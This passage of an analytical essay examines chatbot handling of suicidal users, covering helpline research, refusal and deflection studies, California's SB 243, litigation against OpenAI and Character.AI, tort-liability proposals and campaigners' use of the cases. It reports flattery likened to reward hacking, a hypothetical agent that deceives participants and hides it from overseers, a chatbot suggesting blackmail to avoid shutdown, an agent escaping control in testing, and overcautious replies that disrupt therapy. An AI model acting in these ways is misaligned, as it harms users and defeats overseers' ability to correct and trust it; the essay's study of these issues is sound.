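A message that only gives a helpline number does much less. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined ten months of suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in four places. People who saw a helpline notice were about as likely as others to search for suicide again. Presentation may matter, though. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports that many people called the national line through adverts on search pages that probably already showed a hotline banner.

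Very few studies measure deaths. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* reviews three studies in which authorities put up helpline signs or telephones at places where people had died. Suicides at those places fell in all three studies, and the two that also followed comparison places without signs or phones found no change there. These results are encouraging, but a sign that reaches someone alone at a dangerous place is different from a message that interrupts a conversation.

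Many people who seek help online already know about crisis lines. Those interviewed for *Online help for people with suicidal thoughts* often found referrals a poor fit, and some had already tried the services. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 professionals for *Beyond the Single Turn*. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users gave chatbots' refusals an average rating of 3.64, and professionals gave them 4.07. In interviews, users described shame and feeling they had lost a friend. One man had been angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it was right.

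The scenarios in the survey came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post bad experiences, and the ratings don't show whether a refusal put anyone in more danger. There is also little evidence that ending a conversation abruptly raises the risk of suicide, although it plainly upsets some people. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) takes the opposite view from Miers and Yeh. After finding that chatbots gave their worst replies on self-harm, it called for strict refusal and redirection policies. These studies support including a referral in a reply, but they give little support for sending only a referral.

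### What California and the attorneys general want

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes the crisis-line message a legal duty for companion chatbots. A company may not let its chatbot talk to users without a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and it must publish that protocol, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. From 1 July 2027, companies must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (Plural Policy, 2025).

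Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover legal fees. They can also ask a court to order the company to comply. The minimum payment helps people whose distress is hard to measure in dollars, and recovering fees makes small cases worthwhile for lawyers.

According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. An audit could have tested how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation, whereas a hotline message is easy to provide and check. A protocol for suicidal thoughts also does not address delusions like Allan Brooks's.

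On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and Chai, about the harm done by "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026. According to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*, the attorneys general defined a sycophantic output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by validating doubts or fuelling anger. OpenAI had used nearly the same words about its April 2025 update. The definition is close to alignment researchers' account of reward hacking.

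The attorneys general argued that such outputs may break state laws on defective products, warnings and "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users (Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025)). They also wanted companies to separate decisions about model safety from decisions about revenue, and to notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs (MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*). These requests go much further than SB 243, because a company could not meet them by showing a hotline message. The letter is not binding, but a company that received it can hardly claim later that it did not know about the problem.

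### How often chatbots refuse or deflect

The leading models rarely refuse outright, though one would expect more refusals if liability were making chatbots defensive. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that its Claude 4.5 models refused between 0% and 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. The share of appropriate replies in longer conversations rose from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but the results suggest that a developer can improve replies without making a model refuse more.

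Smaller models refuse people in distress much more often. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Depending on the set of posts, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 20.9% to 28.4%, Llama 3.1 8B 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini 3.3% to 7.0%. Most of the other models had rates close to zero.

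Goel and colleagues then found that reducing refusals does not by itself make a model safer. They removed a direction in two models' activations that was linked to refusing harmful requests. Phi-4-mini's outright refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5% on a sample of Reddit posts that included every post it had previously refused. But the share of its replies with at least one fault, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information, rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. Adding a protocol written with clinicians to the prompt worked much better. It cut faults significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons and made the models that refused most often refuse less. Another language model scored the replies, so these figures are better for comparing conditions than for judging how safe any model is.

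Refusals are only part of the problem, because a model can answer politely and still leave the person without help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but how long they kept recommending it varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94.

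Persistent chatbots did not always give good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. Chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in just 2.0% of all the replies that urged it, although suicide-prevention volunteers learn to work through such obstacles. The chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

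In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer chatbot stopped recommending help sooner than the older one. Miers and Yeh's argument implies that companies would push crisis lines harder as lawsuits mount, so this result counts against it. The result could mean that companies are doing what SB 243 requires and little more, but it could also come from efforts to make chatbots less preachy. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the companies' apps, which may add crisis banners.

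*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested active help more broadly. Clinicians wrote the users' messages in 718 conversations and finalised a list of what a good final reply to each would do. Across 25 models, the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. A company that is liable for harm but not for failing to help would have reason to build such a model, though avoiding harm may also be easier to train. The best model met 74.6% of the calming criteria, so the others could probably do better.

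Excessive caution can disrupt treatment too. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for trauma, patients deliberately revisit a painful memory with a therapist's guidance. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues tested four models on 250 such scenarios in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026). The models often tried to calm the patient or inserted crisis resources, which interrupts the exercise. At the highest severity, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. Few ChatGPT users are doing this therapy, but training a chatbot only for caution would make it less useful to clinicians.

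### The dates of suits and product changes

The main events fall close together.

| Date | Suits and laws | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | The company later builds a stricter model for minors |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI withdraws the flattering GPT-4o update |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Earlier that month, GPT-5 launches with training against sycophancy; after the suit, OpenAI announces parental controls |
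| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | OpenAI releases the GPT-5 it retrained with clinicians |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors |
| December 2025 | Letter from 42 attorneys general | |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Garcia and other families settle or near settlement | |
| February 2026 | A California judge coordinates the suits against OpenAI | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
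| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

The Raines sued after the April withdrawal and GPT-5's training against sycophancy, so their suit cannot have caused either. Garcia's suit against another company might already have worried OpenAI by April, but user complaints are a simpler explanation for the withdrawal. Parental controls and Character.AI's limits on minors are the most likely effects of litigation, since they closely match what the families complained about. The companies could add these measures, which are mostly guardrails and age rules, without changing how the model treats an adult.

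The October retraining came within six weeks of the Raines' suit, but close timing is weak evidence that a suit caused a change when a company updates its products constantly. A company that made relevant changes at random times, averaging one every two months, would have a 39% chance of making at least one in the month after any given lawsuit (1 − e^−0.5). A death can also lead a family to sue and, through press coverage, lead the company to act, without the suit causing the change. On 14 October 2025, with the Raines' suit pending, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some of its restrictions, so fear of damages was clearly not the company's only consideration.

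Researchers could compare companies that families have sued with companies they have not. The suits over deaths described so far do not name Anthropic, which says it has tested its models for sycophancy since 2022 and now runs a classifier that brings up crisis resources. A company can therefore make such changes without being sued over a death. But Anthropic is not a clean comparison, because it also received the attorneys general's letter and knows it could be sued.

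### Liability as a route to safer models

Companies' internal documents would be better evidence of their motives than dates are. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. Suits against tobacco companies made millions of internal pages public in the 1990s. The Raines' lawyers hope to show that OpenAI's safety staff objected to the launch of GPT-4o. But a settlement can end the process before outsiders learn anything, as in Garcia's case. The prospect of discovery may also discourage employees from writing down their worries or running tests that might find a fault. A legal reward for testing would reduce that reluctance.

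The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability could also reduce the dangers of much more capable AI, because developers do not currently bear most of the risks they create (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). He prefers strict liability to negligence law because negligence law only pushes a company to follow established safety practices, and nobody yet has practices that would make a highly capable AI reliable. Strict liability would make a company pay for every harm, which would give it a reason to look for new practices.

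Compensation cannot cover a catastrophe, because the company would go bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. Weil's solution is to add punitive damages when a smaller harm reveals a risk of a much larger one. In his example, an AI agent running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the agent carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

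0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant on top of the $100,000.

Weil acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards far above the actual harm. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen.

Companies could respond by preventing the small, visible harms without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this in the comments under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the large risk. A crisis-line message would not qualify, because it might save a suicidal user but would not make an agent more honest. Retraining a model against flattery would qualify only if the improvement carried over to agents, which the training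 experiments have not yet established. Weil's proposal therefore fits a deceptive agent much better than it fits GPT-4o's conversations with Raine.

Strict liability also does not reward a company for the help it gives, so Weil would do that separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. For a chatbot, a prize for replies that clinicians judge helpful could offset the advantage of replying with a crisis-line message. Weil also wants developers to carry insurance whose coverage increases with their models' capabilities. An insurer would have to assess a start-up before covering it, and the premiums would give the start-up a reason to care about damages it could not pay itself.

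*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes letting victims collect the full award from any company or user at fault, even if the others cannot pay. Its authors expect this to encourage spending on both alignment and insurance, but accept that it might slow smaller developers. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose different rules for different kinds of AI harm. That seems sensible here, because a company can measure a chatbot's replies in advance far more easily than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

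### From child safety to frontier risks

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues that pressure over child safety might also produce rules for more dangerous AI systems. It cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology industry's growth. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares a chatbot to a child's car seat, which companies must test before they sell it. Common Sense Media backed an early version of California's AB 1064 that would have required safety audits of AI models. Weiss thinks the same kind of testing, applied widely, could help find models that assist with weapons or escape human control.

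This argument does not depend on flattery and dangerous behavior by agents having the same cause in training. An auditor with the legal power to inspect a model for harm to children could later inspect it for other things. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety advocate, made a similar point about the lawsuits in the Axios article *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, though he admitted that tests for specific harms are narrower than the testing some people want.

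The legislation passed so far has mostly been narrow. SB 243 lost its requirement for outside audits, and a ban on companion chatbots for children would not cover adults or AI agents. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, welcomes the attention to children but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal rules that require the leading companies to disclose their safety practices and have outsiders audit them, and that include harm to children among the risks covered.

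## How campaigners against extinction risk use the cases

Some campaigners against human extinction go further than Brundage and treat the crisis cases as an early sign of the dangers of advanced AI.

About two weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, Nate Soares told The Guardian that the effect of chatbots on mental health should serve as a warning about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). He called Adam Raine's case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" in smarter AIs, and said that driving teenagers to suicide was "not a behaviour the creators wanted".

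In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, Soares and Yudkowsky are concerned with a fault that OpenAI tried and, in their view, failed to remove. They do not argue that a few deaths today will become many later, though the word "seed" could suggest this. Their argument does not depend on whether chatbots caused the harm. Soares was less careful in the interview, where he said chatbots engage with teenagers in a way that "drives them to suicide". OpenAI disputes this causal claim in court.

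A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Story of AI Might Be This* asks "what hope do we have of controlling a more-advanced AI" if nobody can reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself. The contributor adds that the "same flaws that killed him" could cause a catastrophe for civilisation. The boy's age matches Sewell Setzer's, and no court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

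A December 2025 campaign newsletter, reposted on the blog Ongoing Class Struggle, linked "AI psychosis" to "core unsolved problems in AI". It gave readers the address of a site that lists crisis support and asked them to contact their elected representatives about the threat from AI.

These appeals coincide with a wider effort to reach the general public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 article *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take the danger seriously. Now campaign groups also pay for online videos. The videos on the British group ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid for elsewhere had 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, planned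 to spend $100,000 a month on such projects.

Campaigners also have a reason to choose subjects closer to people's everyday lives. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public worries less about extinction than about job losses or the effect of AI on human relationships. The death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot for months fits the worry about relationships. This incentive is one reason critics accuse campaigners of opportunism. Some of their complaints concern campaigners' motives, but others would hold even if every campaigner were sincere.

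### Grief used for another cause

One complaint is that campaigners use a family's loss to promote something else. Muldowney and Bender made a similar complaint in the week before Soares's interview, though they were answering Stephen Marche's review and did not mention extinction campaigners. Marche had treated Pierre's death as evidence of an extraordinary new power, and they replied, "bro, is that a good thing??" They think the deaths show that a company sold a harmful product, and that treating them as a sign of what AI can do insults the dead. Soares also treats a death as information about AI in general, but he sees it as a sign of poor control, not of impressive power as Marche did.

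Soares's account also fits poorly with the family's. The Raines' lawyers blame OpenAI's deliberate choices, but Soares told a newspaper that the chatbot's creators had not intended the behaviour, which is a more favourable account for a company facing a lawsuit. The legal damage to the family's case is limited, because design-defect law does not require intent. Still, even a sincere campaigner who builds an argument on a family's case ought to avoid weakening that case.

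Families and child-safety groups sometimes make the connection themselves. The Raines' lawyers cited the resignations of OpenAI's safety researchers in their complaint, and the child-safety group Heat Initiative joined the November 2026 suit over AI agents.

Whether victims gain anything from these campaigns depends on what the campaigners ask for. A ban on building superintelligence would have left GPT-4o on sale. A rule requiring companies to let outsiders test models before release could cover long conversations with distressed users as well as dangerous abilities, which would serve both causes. Letters to politicians about "the threat from AI" could lead to either policy.

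### From a chatbot to superintelligence

Other critics think the chatbot cases are weak evidence of extinction risk. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a paid episode for ControlAI, yet he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards finding it "silly to think AI would kill us". The newspaper also reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. This is compatible with a survey that campaigners often cite, in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, because that danger need not be imminent.

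Neither figure shows whether the crisis cases are evidence of such a danger. The contributor assumes that people who fail at an easy task will fail at a harder one of the same kind. But hospitals that cannot get all their staff to wash their hands still carry out heart transplants, because surgeons prepare for a transplant far more carefully. OpenAI might take more care with a system that could escape than it took with GPT-4o. Campaigners can answer that surgeons learned from many early failures, whereas people might not survive their first failure to control a superintelligent system. They can also point out that in July 2026 OpenAI did lose control of an agent, in a test environment it had not properly checked.

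The argument also depends heavily on the word "reliably". The *DelusionEval* replays suggest that developers are clearly better at this than they were when Setzer died, but a failure rate that a company could accept in a chatbot might be far too high in a system that could do irreversible damage. The claim that the "same flaws" would be responsible needs separate evidence. The training experiments have not shown that a tendency to flatter distressed users spreads to anything as serious as sabotage.

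Soares's own version of the argument requires less, only that training gave a model behaviour its developers didn't want and could not easily remove. This describes the April 2025 update to GPT-4o reasonably well, but it is a poor description of OpenAI's decision to bring the model back that August.

### Attention drawn from present victims

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna and Bender made the same demand that year in *Scientific American*. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article about public debate over risk, quotes the *Nature* editorial in order to dispute it. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, has more recently made a similar complaint. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps has polarised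 the field, and that officials now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. She thinks this undermines policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps that each need support. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought in the money, and the money led more people to worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase hype, the argument would still need evidence that the hype reduced work on present harms. The paper is more sympathetic to the complaint that technology executives distract people when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

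Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, on one of three subjects (AI as a threat to human survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits) or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not tone.

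Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares views of immediate harms between people who saw these headlines and the control group. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

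| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P under 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would pass even if no headline had any effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

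Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, run to check the earlier ones, found a small rise instead. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so a slight effect remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi found that people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction.

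This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care much less about present harms, but weaker evidence about what happens when campaigners use the crisis cases. Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments between February and June 2024, before Garcia sued. Each group saw one kind of headline, so nobody saw a chatbot death presented as a warning of extinction. Researchers could test the effect of that framing directly by showing people a report of Raine's death with and without Soares's comment, then asking how strongly they support the lawsuit by Raine's parents or better crisis safeguards.

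The experiments also leave out institutions. Individual readers can worry about two things at once, but legislative committees and foundations must divide limited hearing days and fixed budgets among competing concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

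Legislators have so far been more willing to act on child safety than on extinction. SB 243 is in force, and a Senate committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously. This is some evidence that talk of extinction isn't crowding out child protection, though nobody can observe how much legislators would have done without that talk.

### Moral panic and interested parties

In mid-2025, people began calling "AI psychosis" a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger. They argued that some users would have broken down anyway. They also argued that journalists like stories about technology corrupting people and give much less coverage to reports that a chatbot prevented a suicide. Campaigners for a pause in AI development gain from the alarm, and so do therapists who fear losing clients to a cheap and sympathetic chatbot.

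Some people who make this charge also think flattery is a structural fault of RLHF that companies can't easily fix. The charge is mainly about how many people chatbots have harmed, which nobody has measured well. It has little bearing on what ChatGPT wrote to Raine, because the transcripts record it.

Industry figures make the charge more harshly. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book.

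If alarming language does lead to violence, campaigners should choose their words carefully whatever their motives. But Lehane was explaining a person's actions by what the person had read, and OpenAI resists that reasoning when the text came from ChatGPT. Both men also have interests in the dispute, since Sacks runs a political fund and Lehane works for OpenAI, the company under criticism.

Campaigners have given the charge some substance. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, did badly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. He based the change on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then drew 10 million views. Online video rewards whatever people click on, much as Chai's reward model favoured replies that kept users writing,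 and this puts the same pressure on sincere and cynical presenters.

### Allies who mean different things

Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". They had endorsed a declaration whose priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Some people in the AI safety movement doubt that the goal is the same and worry about "conflationary alliances", coalitions that hold together because their members use the same words with different meanings. A bereaved parent may take safe AI to mean a chatbot that does not encourage a child's despair, while Soares takes it to mean that nobody builds superintelligence with present methods. A law that satisfied the parent could leave the movement with fewer allies,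 and Leicht fears that a narrow fix for children would do this.

Some of these people also reverse the distraction argument, saying that present harms with no link to the core problem take up time that campaigners need to explain it. They support drastic measures, such as strict limits on private ownership of AI chips or an agreement with China to pause development. They think politicians will consider such measures only if they believe companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, and that talk of chatbot deaths can lead politicians to think about making chatbots safer instead.

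Others in the movement see worry about children, jobs and data centres as extra support for policies they all want, and child-safety laws might later extend to more dangerous systems. The crisis cases suit such an alliance better than most present harms do. If the alignment view is right, a campaigner who explains RLHF with the Raine case is describing training methods also used in the systems they fear, whereas data centres' water use is unrelated to extinction risk.

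Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, is more concerned about allies in AI safety. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of them risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would really hurt the companies.

### The coalition that OpenAI paid for

AI companies face the same charge of using children's suffering for their own ends. In 2025 lobbyists for OpenAI opposed a child-safety bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Newsom vetoed it that October. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures, which they merged on 9 January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, prevent manipulation through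 emotional dependency, stop aiming advertising at children and undergo independent annual audits.

A group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety organisations for their support. OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, but the emails to possible supporters did not mention the company, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Standard. The coalition's website did not mention it either. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on learning who was paying. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* that at least two organisations withdrew their support. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before joining and declined, saying "I don't want OpenAI to write their own rules".

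The funding was on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it filed with the state of California in January, gives the committee's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But a charity reading an email would have had no reason to search the state's records.

Ann O'Leary signed that form for OpenAI. She also defended the subpoenas OpenAI sent to Encode and other small groups critical of its plans to become a for-profit business. She described them as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Encode's Nathan Calvin answered that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that its critics simply cared about the issue. It was fair for OpenAI to ask who funded these groups, because people should know who pays for advocacy, but OpenAI's own coalition had not said who funded it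 when it asked for support.

In March 2026 the privacy group EPIC and others asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. In their letter, which EPIC (2026) summarises, they cited lawsuits that at least seven families had brought over suicides and psychiatric hospital stays. They objected that the measure's protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. These critics were also using the crisis cases in a political campaign, but families like those in the cases stood to benefit most directly.

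The next month OpenAI published a plan for child safety. Golin said in Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) that Altman was "trying to generate some good PR". In November OpenAI announced another contribution, this time under its own name, of $2 million for research on children and AI in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Open funding removes the complaint about deception but not the worry that a company may influence the research by which others judge it.

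Golin may be right about Altman's motives, but readers can judge the ballot measure from its text. Whatever OpenAI's motives, a limit on families' ability to sue would be bad for victims, and independent annual audits, which California's legislators dropped from SB 243, would be useful. Hidden funding does harm when an organisation has no time to study the details and relies on who is asking for its support.

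Readers can treat Soares's use of the Raine case in the same way. If a campaigner would cite a striking death 90% of the time whether or not the alignment view is right, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of that view by 90/90, or 1, so the citation is not evidence either way. A campaigner's cynicism would not count against the view either. The transcripts and model tests can change the odds, because they could have turned out differently.
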